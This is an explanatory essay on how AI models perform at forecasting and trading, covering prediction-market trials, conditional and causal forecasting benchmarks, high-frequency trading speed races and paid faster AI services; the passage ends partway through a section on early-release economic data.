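In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi for eight weeks early in 2026. All six lost between 16% and 31% of it. The models often sold contracts before the event resolved, which is expensive when a contract bought for 50 cents can be resold immediately for only 48. Some orders failed because nobody would trade at the model's price. Each model could put no more than 15% of its account into one market, which limited what even a very good forecast could earn.

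The models that used more tokens didn't do better either. Claude Opus 4.5 used the most computing and lost 26%, while Grok 4.20 used the least and lost 20%. Six models are too few to show that computing has no effect, and Zhang and colleagues didn't test any model at two effort levels. Most of the bets the models held to the end were about the weather, so the results are weak evidence of how models would do on politics or business.

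The same six models also had a month to trade on Polymarket, where they could choose from all its markets. They lost only about 1% on average, and the one model that made no trades had the best result.

*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed old Kalshi trading data and found that simple agents could do poorly because of fees and bad bets, while an ordinary trading formula that accounted for fees could stay competitive when prices were volatile. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reported that some AI agents made money in live stock and cryptocurrency trading, but none was consistently best. One agent's return on Tesla shares ranged from −39% to +22%, depending on which language model it used.

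All of these tests used models older than the best available in December 2026, and most of the agents had fairly simple scaffolds. Better systems may well be making money, but their owners have little reason to publish their methods.

### The profit claims

The most striking claims come from founders of two companies, Preseen and FutureSearch. Astral Codex Ten reported in July that one founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and the other said his was beating the stock market by 25%. Neither company seems to have published audited returns.

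FutureSearch publishes a stock portfolio, which may be the one behind the 25% claim. In August 2025 it forecast the finances of every company in the S&P 500, then made imaginary bets on shares it considered underpriced and against those it considered overpriced. FutureSearch reports that the portfolio gained 27.5% over about a year, compared with 23.5% for the index. Those figures exclude commissions, dividends and the cost of borrowing shares to bet against. The portfolio was also slightly more volatile, so its return for the risk taken was a little lower than the index's.

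In May 2026, FutureSearch put the portfolio's annualised alpha, its return after allowing for movements in the whole market, at 21%. A few months later, the figure was 10.9%. The portfolio's value varied enough that one year of results leaves a standard error of about 13 points on the later figure, so the true alpha could easily be zero.

Luck can also produce a gain as large as 25 points. Among 100 portfolios with similar volatility and no real edge, about three would have an alpha of at least 25% in a given year, and their owners would be the ones reporting their results. Outsiders can't correct for this survivorship bias unless they know how many people tried. Choosing a good moment to report has a similar effect. In Prediction Arena, Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% after less than four weeks but finished down 20%.

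If the founder turned $35 into $2 million as described, luck is a poor explanation. That is 57,000 times the original stake, and a person making fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever reaching it. Tens of thousands of people may have tried, but far fewer have built AI forecasters. The bigger doubts, which audited statements would settle, are whether the founder added money along the way or had other accounts that lost money.

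The total is possible even in a market with small bets. According to Astral Codex Ten, AI systems can bet on hundreds of markets a week. At 300 a week for 30 weeks, a system would need to average about $220 a market, which is less than twice the $125 in the example above. Needing to cover so many markets favours an AI system over an equally accurate person, who might need hours to research each one. Much of the profit may come from covering many markets cheaply rather than spending heavily on each forecast.

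Profits like these can't keep growing at the same rate. Another seven months of such growth would turn $2 million into more than $100 billion, and the founder said his system had already taken the easy money on Kalshi. Every dollar won on a prediction market also comes from another trader. There seems to be little public evidence on how much bots win from casual bettors and how much from each other. But once the casual bettors' losses are shared among enough bots, a better forecast will mostly earn money from traders who paid for a slightly worse one.

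## Conditional, causal and long-range questions

Most of the forecasts so far have been about events the forecaster cannot influence, such as an interest-rate decision. A company choosing a strategy wants to know the effects of its own actions, such as how many customers will leave if it raises its price, or whether a rival will respond if it enters a market.

A conditional forecast, written P(Y | X), gives the chance of an outcome Y in the futures where X happens. It can be very different from a causal forecast, written P(Y | do(X)), which gives the chance of Y if somebody makes X happen and changes nothing else. The company needs the causal forecast to decide whether to do X.

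### When a correct forecast misleads

Alexander gives the example of someone asking in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. The correct answer may be yes even if the Democrats do no harm, because a weak economy under a Republican president helps them win and may still be weak a year later.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the economy will be weak on election day. The Democrats win 80% of the time if it is weak and 40% of the time if it is strong. Whoever wins, a weak economy has a 70% chance of being bad in 2027 and a strong one has a 20% chance. The economy is therefore bad in 53% of the futures where the Democrats win and 33% of those where they lose, even though the winner has no effect on it.

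An investor deciding what to own after a Democratic win can use the 53% as it stands, but a business that donates to the Republicans to protect the economy would be wasting its money. Companies can misread their own records in the same way. If a firm usually cuts its prices when demand is falling, its sales will tend to be low after price cuts, even if every cut helped.

FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all sell conditional forecasts. *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that FutureSearch's system forecasts the outcome with and without the condition in a single run, which keeps the two answers consistent. But the 53% and 33% in the example are consistent too. Prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they have to refund every bet if the condition isn't met. They can't settle causal questions, because only one of the two futures happens.

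Alexander reported in November 2026 that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI models on conditional questions. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, as if they had partly misunderstood the concept. The experts he spoke to thought that current models were still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they expected gradual improvement.

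### Replaying a game with one thing changed

The institute's researchers have since turned to Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization, in which several civilizations expand, trade and fight. The researchers can save a game, change one thing and play on. In June, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) gave AI models a written report of each game at turn 60 and asked what would happen later. The researchers then switched one civilization's government to a republic in some games and added 500 gold to its treasury in others.

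All nine models forecast the altered games better when they knew about the change, by an average of 0.013 to 0.062. In a control test with Claude Opus 4.5, a meaningless condition barely affected the Brier score (0.165, compared with 0.169 for no condition), but the switch to a republic raised it to 0.360, a much worse score. The model was evidently reacting to the content of the condition, but this result is hard to reconcile with the gains. Lee et al. describe these tests as demonstrations.

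The institute expanded the benchmark in November, and *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives results for 24 models. This time the researchers replayed each of eight games 1,000 times from turn 60, so they knew how likely each event was. The models made a forecast, learned one true fact about the later turns and forecast again. This tests conditional rather than causal forecasting, because nobody intervened in the game.

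When the fact shifted the true chance by more than 5 points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they often moved them too far or not far enough, and on average the forecasts became no more accurate. The revised forecasts had an average squared error of 0.119, equivalent to missing the true chance by about 34 points. Ignoring the fact and using the frequency of similar events in other games gave 0.064, and no model beat that. A forecaster who knew the true chance before the fact was revealed, and then ignored the fact, would have scored 0.015, so most of the models' error came from forecasting Freeciv badly even before they had to account for the fact.

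The models did better on a causal question in a disease simulator. Lee and colleagues asked how many of 5,000 simulated people would catch a disease if 25%, 50% or 90% of them received a vaccine on day 21. All 23 models in this comparison beat a forecast that ignored the vaccine. But when no one was vaccinated, only 7 of 24 models beat the standard epidemic equations, which a laptop can solve almost instantly. The researchers ran the models at the lowest available reasoning setting, so more reasoning might have helped.

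Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested eleven models with reasoning turned on. They made eleven kinds of change to saved Freeciv games, played on with and without each change, and scored how well the models predicted the difference:

score = 1 − (total error in the predicted effects / total size of the real effects)

Predicting no effect scores zero. If a change adds 10 units, a prediction of 15 scores 0.5 and a prediction of 25 scores −0.5. Most models predicted the direction of the effects better than chance, but nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting, worse than if they had always predicted no effect. The models' predictions also shifted about as much in response to trivial changes, which Li and colleagues included as placebos, as to real ones.

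Knowledge of the game helped a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored +0.13 when it had tools and a manual describing the game's rules and patterns from 447 other worlds. Even a perfect forecaster would score only about +0.39, because the game is partly random. A structured reasoning procedure also improved the predictions of the strongest model Li and colleagues tested it on. A company's nearest equivalent to the manual is its record of past price changes and product launches. Rivals can't buy that record from an AI developer, but it covers only one history of one market, while the manual drew on 447 worlds.

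### A thousand branches

Extra computing could help turn conditional forecasts into causal ones. The method is to forecast the outcome separately for each combination of background conditions, and then average:

P(Y | do(X)) = sum over combinations z of P(Y | X, z) × P(z)

In the election example, the only background condition is whether the economy is weak on election day. The sum is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 20% = 45% whichever party wins, so the false gap of 20 points disappears.

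Real decisions have many more background conditions. Alexander points out that ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 branches (2¹⁰). A person who spent an hour on each would need about six months of full-time work. At $1 to $5 a forecast, an agent could forecast them all for about $1,000 to $5,000. In *Conditional Trees*, the Forecasting Research Institute had human experts build simplified networks of linked questions instead of forecasting every branch.

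Each added variable doubles the number of branches, so twenty variables would need more than a million forecasts. A firm that spends ten times as much as its rival can therefore include only three more variables.

The sum also gives the right answer only if the list contains the right variables. If it leaves out the state of the economy on election day, most of the false gap may remain even after a thousand branches about other things. Adding a variable can make the answer worse. If the list includes interest rates after the election, which the winner may influence, holding them fixed removes part of the effect the forecaster is trying to measure. Deciding which variables are causes and which are consequences takes a theory of how the economy works.

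The probability in each branch is also just the model's estimate. If the model is wrong about what Democrats do to the economy, the error would affect every branch, and there is little data to correct it because few past elections match any one of the 1,024 combinations. Alexander knew of at least one company that tries something like this method, but knew of no study of how well it works.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes several models' weekly forecasts of the risk of various catastrophes, including how that risk would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. A government considering whether to slow AI down would need to be careful about reading these forecasts as causal. If rivalry between states speeds AI up, that rivalry may also raise the risk of catastrophe in other ways.

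### Misjudging leaders and institutions

A strategist also has to predict what other people will decide. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues at FutureSearch, 2026) examined how AI agents go wrong on such questions. It used BTF-3's predecessor, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions about the last months of 2025.

BTF-2 can reportedly detect a difference of 0.004 in Brier score, but that is a little optimistic, since even the narrowest margin of error in the paper's comparisons is about ±0.0045. The gap of 0.011 between the paper's best forecaster and the best single agent is large enough to be clear.

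| Forecaster | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 agent | 0.152 | $0.24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro agent | 0.141 | $0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 0.130 | $0.55 |
| Average of four runs (Opus twice) | 0.125 | $1.64 (calculated) |
| FutureSearch's best forecaster | 0.119 | $1.68 |

The more expensive forecasters were more accurate, but they also used different models and methods. FutureSearch's best forecaster combined several runs, adjusted its probabilities using past results and corrected for known biases, so part of its lead came from work FutureSearch had already done.

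Running the same agent again would not have fixed many of the worst forecasts. Liptay and colleagues ran the Opus agent eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On 89 of them, all eight forecasts were on the wrong side of 50%. Some of those outcomes may have been unlikely, or the deciding fact may have been missing from the saved web pages.

The better forecaster focused much more on how it might be wrong. A pre-mortem, which involves imagining that the forecast has failed and explaining why, was among the three most prominent features of 38% of its explanations, compared with 10% of the Opus agent's. It also gave more space to other points of view and to unlikely shocks. However, FutureSearch had designed a structure for these explanations, which may partly explain the difference, and nobody tested whether the pre-mortems themselves improved accuracy.

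Expert human forecasters then reviewed 130 of the Opus agent's worst forecasts and found significant reasoning errors in 24. Some were errors of technique, such as relying on a historical frequency after the process behind it had changed. The strategic errors mostly involved misjudging what leaders wanted or whether they would do what they had announced.

One question asked whether Nigerian university lecturers would declare a strike of at least a week before the end of 2025. Their union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president promised that the next phase would be "total". The agent gave a 72% chance, and 75% when the researchers ran it again. The better forecaster gave 30%, because talks were making progress and the union usually gave the government a grace period. The union suspended the strike and later signed an agreement. More searching was not the obvious remedy for the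 agent's error, because it had already read that the union would meet again before deciding on a longer strike but left this out of its final analysis.

The agent made the opposite mistake on a Brazilian recycling bill that had repeatedly been scheduled for a vote but never voted on. The agent gave the bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year, while the better forecaster gave it 70%, and it passed. Liptay and colleagues classed the agent's error as a failure to understand the incentives of the people involved.

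### Choosing between ventures

Csaszar and colleagues tested a decision closer to business strategy by asking which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money. The models and people saw only anonymous summaries of the projects. Each model compared every pair once in each order, for 870 comparisons. The researchers spread the same comparisons across 346 managers and had three investors with MBA training rank all 30 projects.

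The best model's ranking correlated with the final ranking at 0.74. The investors' correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the managers' combined ranking correlated at 0.19. The best investor ordered 67% of pairs correctly according to the detailed results, though the paper's summary gives 60%. The best model's lead over that investor was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063).

Raising GPT-5's effort setting made little difference. At both low and high effort, its correlation was between 0.67 and 0.71, as were those of the other GPT-5 models except the smallest. With only 30 projects, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. Results for other models were mixed. One version of Grok 4 did far better with reasoning than without it, while DeepSeek's reasoning model did worse than its ordinary chat model.

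A more accurate ranking didn't always lead to a better portfolio, either. The projects raised between $10 and about $482,000, so finding the few big successes mattered most. The best investor ranked the projects more accurately overall than the managers did, but the investor's top five raised 50% as much as the best possible five, compared with 85% for the managers' top five.

The study also leaves out much of what makes strategy difficult. The summaries gave everyone the same information, the campaigns ended within weeks, and the forecasters' choices had no effect on the results. Csaszar and colleagues suggest that future studies cover longer horizons and cases where competitors respond.

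### Forecasts of AI progress

Longer horizons seem to expose weaknesses that do not show up in short tournaments. In BTF-3, the choice of scaffold mattered more at 60 days than at 30. In the Freeciv games, the true value 150 turns ahead exceeded the forecast's 75th percentile 56% of the time across the 24 models, rather than the about 25% expected of well-calibrated forecasts. The models had allowed for too little growth, and Lee and colleagues found the same problem in forecasts of historical measles cases.

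Human forecasters have made a similar mistake about AI. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve a problem like the Millennium problems. Alpöge and Claude proved one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

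Todd thinks his early forecasts were too low partly because he didn't know whether the 2024 acceleration in AI progress would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. Many of the other missed forecasts probably also depended on whether the faster progress would continue, so they may be closer to one shared mistake than to many separate ones.

Some forecasts were accurate or too high. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated the result on a cybersecurity test by 20 points. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace predicted in the AI 2027 scenario, and later raised this to about 75%.

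Little evidence suggests that more computing power would have prevented these errors. Alexander reports that AI forecasters also underestimated AI progress. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that some people did well because they took straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously, even when the results sounded like science fiction. The charts were public, and extending a line takes almost no computation. Nardo expects this advantage to shrink as politics and the economy shape AI more, because the same people have been worse at forecasting those.

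### When rivals react

Some forecasts change the thing they predict. Suppose a consultancy publishes the chance that a new market will become crowded. If it gives more than 50%, most companies stay away and the true chance falls to 20%. If it gives 50% or less, they enter and the true chance rises to 80%. No amount of computing can produce a correct forecast here, because every possible forecast is wrong once published. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) sets out the general version of this problem.

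A forecast can still be correct if companies react to it more gradually. If the true chance of crowding is 80% minus 0.6 times the published forecast, then a forecast of 50% is correct. The consultancy can find that forecast only if it knows how strongly companies will react.

The consultancy could instead forecast profits for each possible number of entrants. Such a forecast can remain correct however many companies enter, provided that publishing it affects profits only by changing the number of entrants, and that no other factor affects both entry and profits. But a company deciding whether to enter still has to predict how many others will.

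Keeping the forecast secret helps only until the company acts on it. Rivals may notice it buying land or hiring engineers and change their own plans. The Freeciv experiments are a poor guide to how rivals would react, because the game's computer-controlled civilizations follow fixed rules. Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt.

A rival can also make itself unpredictable on purpose. If it tosses a coin to choose between launching a product in spring and in autumn, the best possible forecast is 50%, however much a competitor spends. This makes sense only if the rival would do about equally well with either date. Most companies have reasons to prefer one, and a good forecaster may be able to work them out.

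## High-frequency trading: paying for speed

A firm can also get ahead of its rivals by learning the same thing sooner. High-frequency trading firms, which use computers to trade shares and futures within fractions of a second, have spent hundreds of millions of dollars to learn of price changes a few thousandths of a second before other traders. Economists have measured how long these leads lasted, how much the firms earned from them and who paid for them.

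### One stale quote

Latency arbitrage exploits delay, or latency, by trading at a price that does not yet reflect public information. Suppose a market maker, a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell, trades shares in a New York fund that tracks the S&P 500. It offers to buy 1,000 shares at $99.99 each and to sell 1,000 at $100.01. The market maker earns the 2-cent difference, called the spread, when ordinary investors buy and sell in roughly equal numbers.

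Then S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on the same index that trade in Chicago, jump in price, and each fund share is suddenly worth $100.06. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is now stale. The market maker sends the exchange a cancellation, while ten other fast firms that saw the same jump send orders to buy. The exchange processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody makes any money. If a buy order arrives first, the firm that sent it gets 1,000 shares for 5 cents less than each is worth and makes $50 at the market maker's expense, while the other nine firms get nothing.

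If all 11 firms are equally fast, the market maker loses ten of every 11 of these races. It can buy faster equipment or widen its spread, and a wider spread costs ordinary investors money on every trade. All the firms saw the same public price from Chicago, and one of them acted on it first, without predicting anything or having private information.

### From Chicago to New York

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) describes how firms sped up this link. The older fibre-optic cables followed railway lines and went round mountains, so a signal took about 16 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) to reach New York and come back. In 2010 Spread Networks finished a nearly straight cable, at an estimated cost of $300 million, which cut the round trip to about 13 milliseconds.

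Light travels through glass at only about two-thirds of its speed in air, so firms then built chains of microwave towers. These cut the round trip to about 10 milliseconds at first and later to 8.1. Light travelling in a straight line through air would take about 7.9, so almost nothing is left to gain on this route. Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest (2014) estimated in *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* that the new cable and the microwave networks cost more than $500 million to build and run for five years.

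Spread's cable was the fastest link for only about two years. In 2017 the telecoms company Zayo agreed to buy Spread Networks for $127 million, less than half the cable's estimated cost.

### A prize that competition did not shrink

Budish and colleagues measured how long price gaps between the Chicago future and the New York fund stayed open. The median arbitrage opportunity lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011. A firm that took 20 milliseconds to react could have caught more than half of the opportunities in 2005 but would have missed more than half in 2011.

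The median profit per opportunity stayed at about 0.08 index points, or $4 per futures contract. It depended on how far the price had jumped before anyone reacted, and faster reactions don't make the jumps smaller. The number of opportunities rose and fell with the market's volatility. There were about 800 on an average day, and Budish and colleagues estimated their total value at about $75 million a year for this one pair of investments.

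The researchers also built a model of how firms decide whether to compete. Suppose stale quotes are worth L dollars a year to whoever gets to them first, and it costs c dollars a year to be as fast as the fastest firms. If N equally fast firms compete, each can expect to win L/N. Firms keep joining until the winnings only just cover the cost, much as Grossman and Stiglitz's traders keep paying for research, so

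N × c = L

If L is $10 million and c is $1 million, ten firms compete and spend $10 million between them. If a new cable raises c to $2 million, only five firms compete, but they still spend $10 million. Market makers have to recover their losses through the spread, so in the model ordinary investors pay the full $10 million.

In the model, no firm profits from speed, because any firm can buy the same equipment. Real firms may do better if they have skills or locations that others can't buy.

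### Races in London

Ordinary market data show which orders succeeded but not which ones arrived too late, which NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* compares to seeing only the winner of a race. In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used 2.2 billion messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange, covering 43 trading days in autumn 2015. The messages included failed orders and failed cancellations, so the researchers could see the losers too.

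Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest British companies. That is about 51,000 races across the index in a trading day of eight and a half hours. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and they accounted for about 20% of all trading volume.

Each race was worth only about half a tick on average, where a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can move. But together the races cost about 0.5 basis points on all trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. Aquilina and colleagues estimated that a market design without latency arbitrage would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17%, not counting fees, and that the races were worth about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is less certain because they extrapolated it from two months in one country.

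Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and more than 80% of the losses, so even the best firms often lost to each other. One reason is that response times vary slightly between races. Suppose two firms' times each vary randomly with a standard deviation of 5 microseconds. A firm that is 1 microsecond faster on average will win 56% of their races, and one that is 10 microseconds faster will win 92%. Although the winner of each race takes the whole prize, a tiny average lead may bring only a modestly larger share of the prizes over thousands of races.

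Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2019), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, ranked high-frequency firms in the Swedish stock market by speed and found that differences in relative speed explained large differences in trading performance. A few firms took a disproportionate share of the revenue, and the differences between firms persisted. The Stockholm exchange sold faster connections during this period, and firms that moved up the speed ranking as a result did better afterwards, which suggests that the advantage of fast firms didn't come only from being better run.

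The cable gave its users a lead for a year or two, but some firms in the Swedish data stayed near the top for much longer, presumably by paying for each upgrade as it came.

### Who benefits from faster prices

Hirshleifer also distinguished foreknowledge, which is learning early what everyone will find out anyway, from discovery, which reveals something that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Latency arbitrage is an extreme case of foreknowledge. Spread's cable brought Chicago prices to New York about 1.5 milliseconds sooner. In Hirshleifer's corn example, people who learned about the harvest early enough could prepare for it, but 1.5 milliseconds is too short to change what anyone plants or builds. The firm that arrives first gains almost exactly what the market maker loses, and the money spent on the cable produces almost nothing else.

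The main reply is that faster traders make markets work better. *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, 2011) studied a 2003 change at the New York Stock Exchange that made automated trading easier and was introduced for different shares at different times. The change narrowed spreads, especially for large companies. *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) found that high-frequency firms tended to buy before lasting price rises and sell before lasting falls, which moved prices towards the right level. But the firms anticipated these price changes by only seconds.

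Speed can also protect market makers. In *Trading Fast and Slow* (2015), Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues studied one of Stockholm's faster connections and found that market makers were its main buyers. They used it to avoid trading at stale prices, and trading became cheaper even for firms that hadn't bought it.

Other evidence, however, suggests that speed gaps between firms raise trading costs. Heavy rain between Chicago and New York can interrupt the microwave signals, which leaves every firm on cable and removes the fastest firms' lead. Shkilko and Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* (2020) that trading costs fell when this happened. Trading costs also fell when a network operator gave more firms access to microwave speeds. Average speed fell in the first case and rose in the second, so the gap between firms seems to have mattered more than how fast they were.

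These results are fairly consistent. Replacing human market makers with computers probably saved investors a lot of money, and a faster connection helps when market makers buy it to protect their quotes. Neither finding implies that investors gain when a few firms get another microsecond ahead of everyone else.

### Auctions and speed bumps

Budish and colleagues proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. The exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, treat them as simultaneous, and match them all at a single price.

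This would help the market maker in the stale-quote example in two ways. If it were 100 microseconds slower than the fastest firm, it would lose the race only if the Chicago price jumped in the last 100 microseconds or so before an auction, which is 0.1% of the time. Even then, the ten firms trying to buy its shares would have to compete on price. A firm that offered $100.01 would lose to one that offered $100.02, and bidding would push the price close to $100.06, so most of the $50 would go to the market maker.

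Exchanges have had little reason to switch. The venture capital firm a16z crypto writes in its introduction to a talk by Budish that modern stock exchanges make their money from selling data and speed, not from trading fees. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose some of that income.

The few batch auctions that exchanges have run are imperfect tests. The Taiwan Stock Exchange matched orders every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. The pandemic crash came the same month, so the effect of the switch is hard to isolate. In Europe, Cboe has run short auctions alongside continuous trading since 2015. They attracted more business after the EU limited trading in dark pools (venues that hide orders before they trade) in 2018, so their growth may reflect the new rules as much as traders' dislike of the speed race.

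A speed bump deliberately delays incoming orders. The US exchange IEX sends them through 38 miles of coiled cable, which adds 350 microseconds. A delay that applies equally to every message doesn't help market makers, because their cancellations are delayed too. It does help investors whose orders IEX adjusts automatically, because IEX receives new prices from other exchanges without the delay and can update these orders before a faster trader reaches them. IEX later added an order type whose price it adjusts to avoid a bad trade when a formula predicts that the market price is about to change. The trading firm Citadel Securities sued the US Securities and Exchange Commission for approving this order type and lost in 2022.

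Other exchanges have delayed only the orders that accept somebody else's quote. The Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a random delay of 1 to 3 milliseconds in 2015, with an exemption for some orders from market makers. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that the delay helped fast market makers on Alpha but made trading more expensive elsewhere. *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no effect on trading costs across the Canadian market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, so neither study isolates the effect of the delay. A regulator has to weigh the protection such a delay gives market makers against stale prices with the risk that they could use the extra time to withdraw quotes an investor was about to accept.

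### A fast forecast against a better one

High-frequency traders profit from speed only if they are faster than their rivals, so a trader who reaches a stale quote a microsecond late gets nothing. A small forecasting error tends to matter less. A manufacturer that thinks demand has a 68% chance of rising, when the true chance is 70%, will usually make the same decision as one that knows the exact figure.

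But the profit from accuracy can also depend on rank when forecasters trade on their forecasts. In the earlier prediction market, every 1,000 contracts bought raises the price by 1 cent, and we ignore fees here. The price starts at 50 cents, and the true chance is 57%. A careful forecaster correctly estimates 57%, while a hasty one estimates 55%. If the careful forecaster trades first, she buys 7,000 contracts and makes $245 on average. If the hasty one trades first, he buys 5,000 contracts and makes $225 on average. The price is then 55 cents, so the careful forecaster can make only $20 on average, 92% less than if she had traded first.

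The result changes if the two traders know different things. Suppose the first trader's research justifies raising the price from 50 to 55 cents, and the second has separate information that shows the true chance is 60%. The second trader can still make $125. Speed therefore matters most when rivals are likely to reach the same conclusion. In the controlled forecasting experiments, the strongest general AI models made very similar predictions. If many traders rent these models and give them the same public news, they will often want to buy the same contracts, and the fastest will get the best prices.

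### Paying for faster AI

AI developers now sell speed separately from intelligence. On 13 August 2026, OpenAI offered some customers a service that used Cerebras chips to run its GPT-5.6 Sol model up to 14 times faster than usual, at up to 750 output tokens a second. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the service as a way of "turning speed into a competitive advantage" and suggests using it to analyse market signals "while conditions are still changing".

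PYMNTS's *Speed Becomes the Product as OpenAI and Google Sell Faster AI* (2026) reported that the trading firm Jane Street was an early customer of Ultrafast, along with Podium, Basis and Rogo. Jane Street's only comment in OpenAI's announcement was about how its developers work with AI models, which doesn't show that the firm uses Ultrafast to trade.

By 1 October, OpenAI was selling an Ultrafast version of its stronger GPT-6 Astra through its API, the service that lets customers' software call its models. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that it runs up to eight times as fast as the standard version. It cost six times as much, at $60 per million input tokens and $300 per million output tokens. If a trader has the model read a 20,000-token court ruling and write 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the standard version costs 35 cents and Ultrafast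 costs $2.10. If the standard version takes 40 seconds, the trader pays an extra $1.75 to save up to 35 seconds.

OpenAI's price list, *Flagship models*, also includes a discount on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra for customers who are willing to wait.

| GPT-6.2 Astra service | Price per million output tokens | Compared with Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Background request, finished within 8 hours | $24 | 0.6 times |
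| Background request, finished within 2 hours | $28 | 0.7 times |
| Standard | $40 | 1 |
| Fast | $80 | 2 times |
| Ultrafast until 28 February 2027 | $120 | 3 times |
| Ultrafast from 1 March 2027 | $240 | 6 times |

Anthropic sells a similar service, *Fast mode*, which produces tokens up to 2.5 times as fast from the same model. It initially cost $150 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, six times the standard price, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic charged $50. The price of speed can also rise, as the scheduled increase for Ultrafast shows.

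Even Ultrafast is far too slow for the races in London. At 750 tokens a second, a model takes about 1.3 milliseconds to write one token, and more than a hundred typical races could finish in that time. Latency arbitrage only requires comparing two prices, which specialised hardware can do without a language model. A language model is more likely to help when traders compete over seconds or minutes and must first understand a text such as a court ruling, a company's accounts or a new law.

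Faster models also let a trader use more test-time compute before a deadline. If a price is likely to move within ten seconds, a model running at GPT-5.6 Sol's standard speed of roughly 54 tokens a second can write about 540 tokens of reasoning. Ultrafast allows up to 7,500. In the FutureSim experiment, GPT 5.5's forecasts were much worse with no reasoning than with some, but stopped improving at the highest effort settings. The extra tokens should therefore help most when a trader would otherwise have time for very little reasoning. They would have done little for the bots in Metaculus's tournaments, which had 90 minutes for each question.

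Faster token generation doesn't shorten delays outside the model, such as the time a website takes to load or an exchange takes to accept an order. OpenAI's guide to its mid-priced service, *Fast mode*, advises customers who have reached 1 million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. If traffic rises too quickly, OpenAI may process some requests at the standard speed and price. A trading firm that sends thousands of requests when news breaks could therefore lose the faster service just when it needs it. OpenAI doesn't guarantee response times for GPT-6 Astra in Fast mode. The Fast mode rules don't cover Ultrafast, which is a separate service, according to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*.

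GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast may have given its first customers an exclusive lead, but only for the seven weeks between its August preview and its release to API customers. A firm that runs models in its own data centre might stay ahead for longer. For firms that rent the same service, speed becomes another cost of competing. If five rivals all switch from standard GPT-6 Astra to Ultrafast, none gains on the others, and each pays six times as much per token.

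## Early survey data, private exit polls and satellite images: paying for information

High-frequency traders all see the same public prices and compete to react first. Investors can also pay for information that the public gets later or never gets. They have bought early access to a consumer survey, private exit polls for a referendum and satellite images of car parks, and all three cases are documented well enough to compare what buyers paid with what they gained.

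### Two seconds of consumer sentiment

The University of Michigan surveys American households by telephone and publishes an index of how they feel about the economy. Surprises in the index often move share prices. In 2007 the news company Thomson Reuters began paying the university more than $1 million a year for the exclusive right to distribute the index, which it released early to its best-paying clients. *The challenge of cracking down on ‘insider trading lite’* (Parloff, 2013) gives the fees, and *Thomson Reuters suspends early release of key data* (The Baron, 2013) gives the number of clients.

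| Time of release | Who received the index | Price |
|---|---|---|
| 9:54:58 | About a dozen high-speed trading clients | $5,000 a month, plus $1,025 for the connection |
| 9:55:00 | Ordinary Thomson Reuters subscribers | Their usual subscription |
| 10:00:00 | The public | Free |

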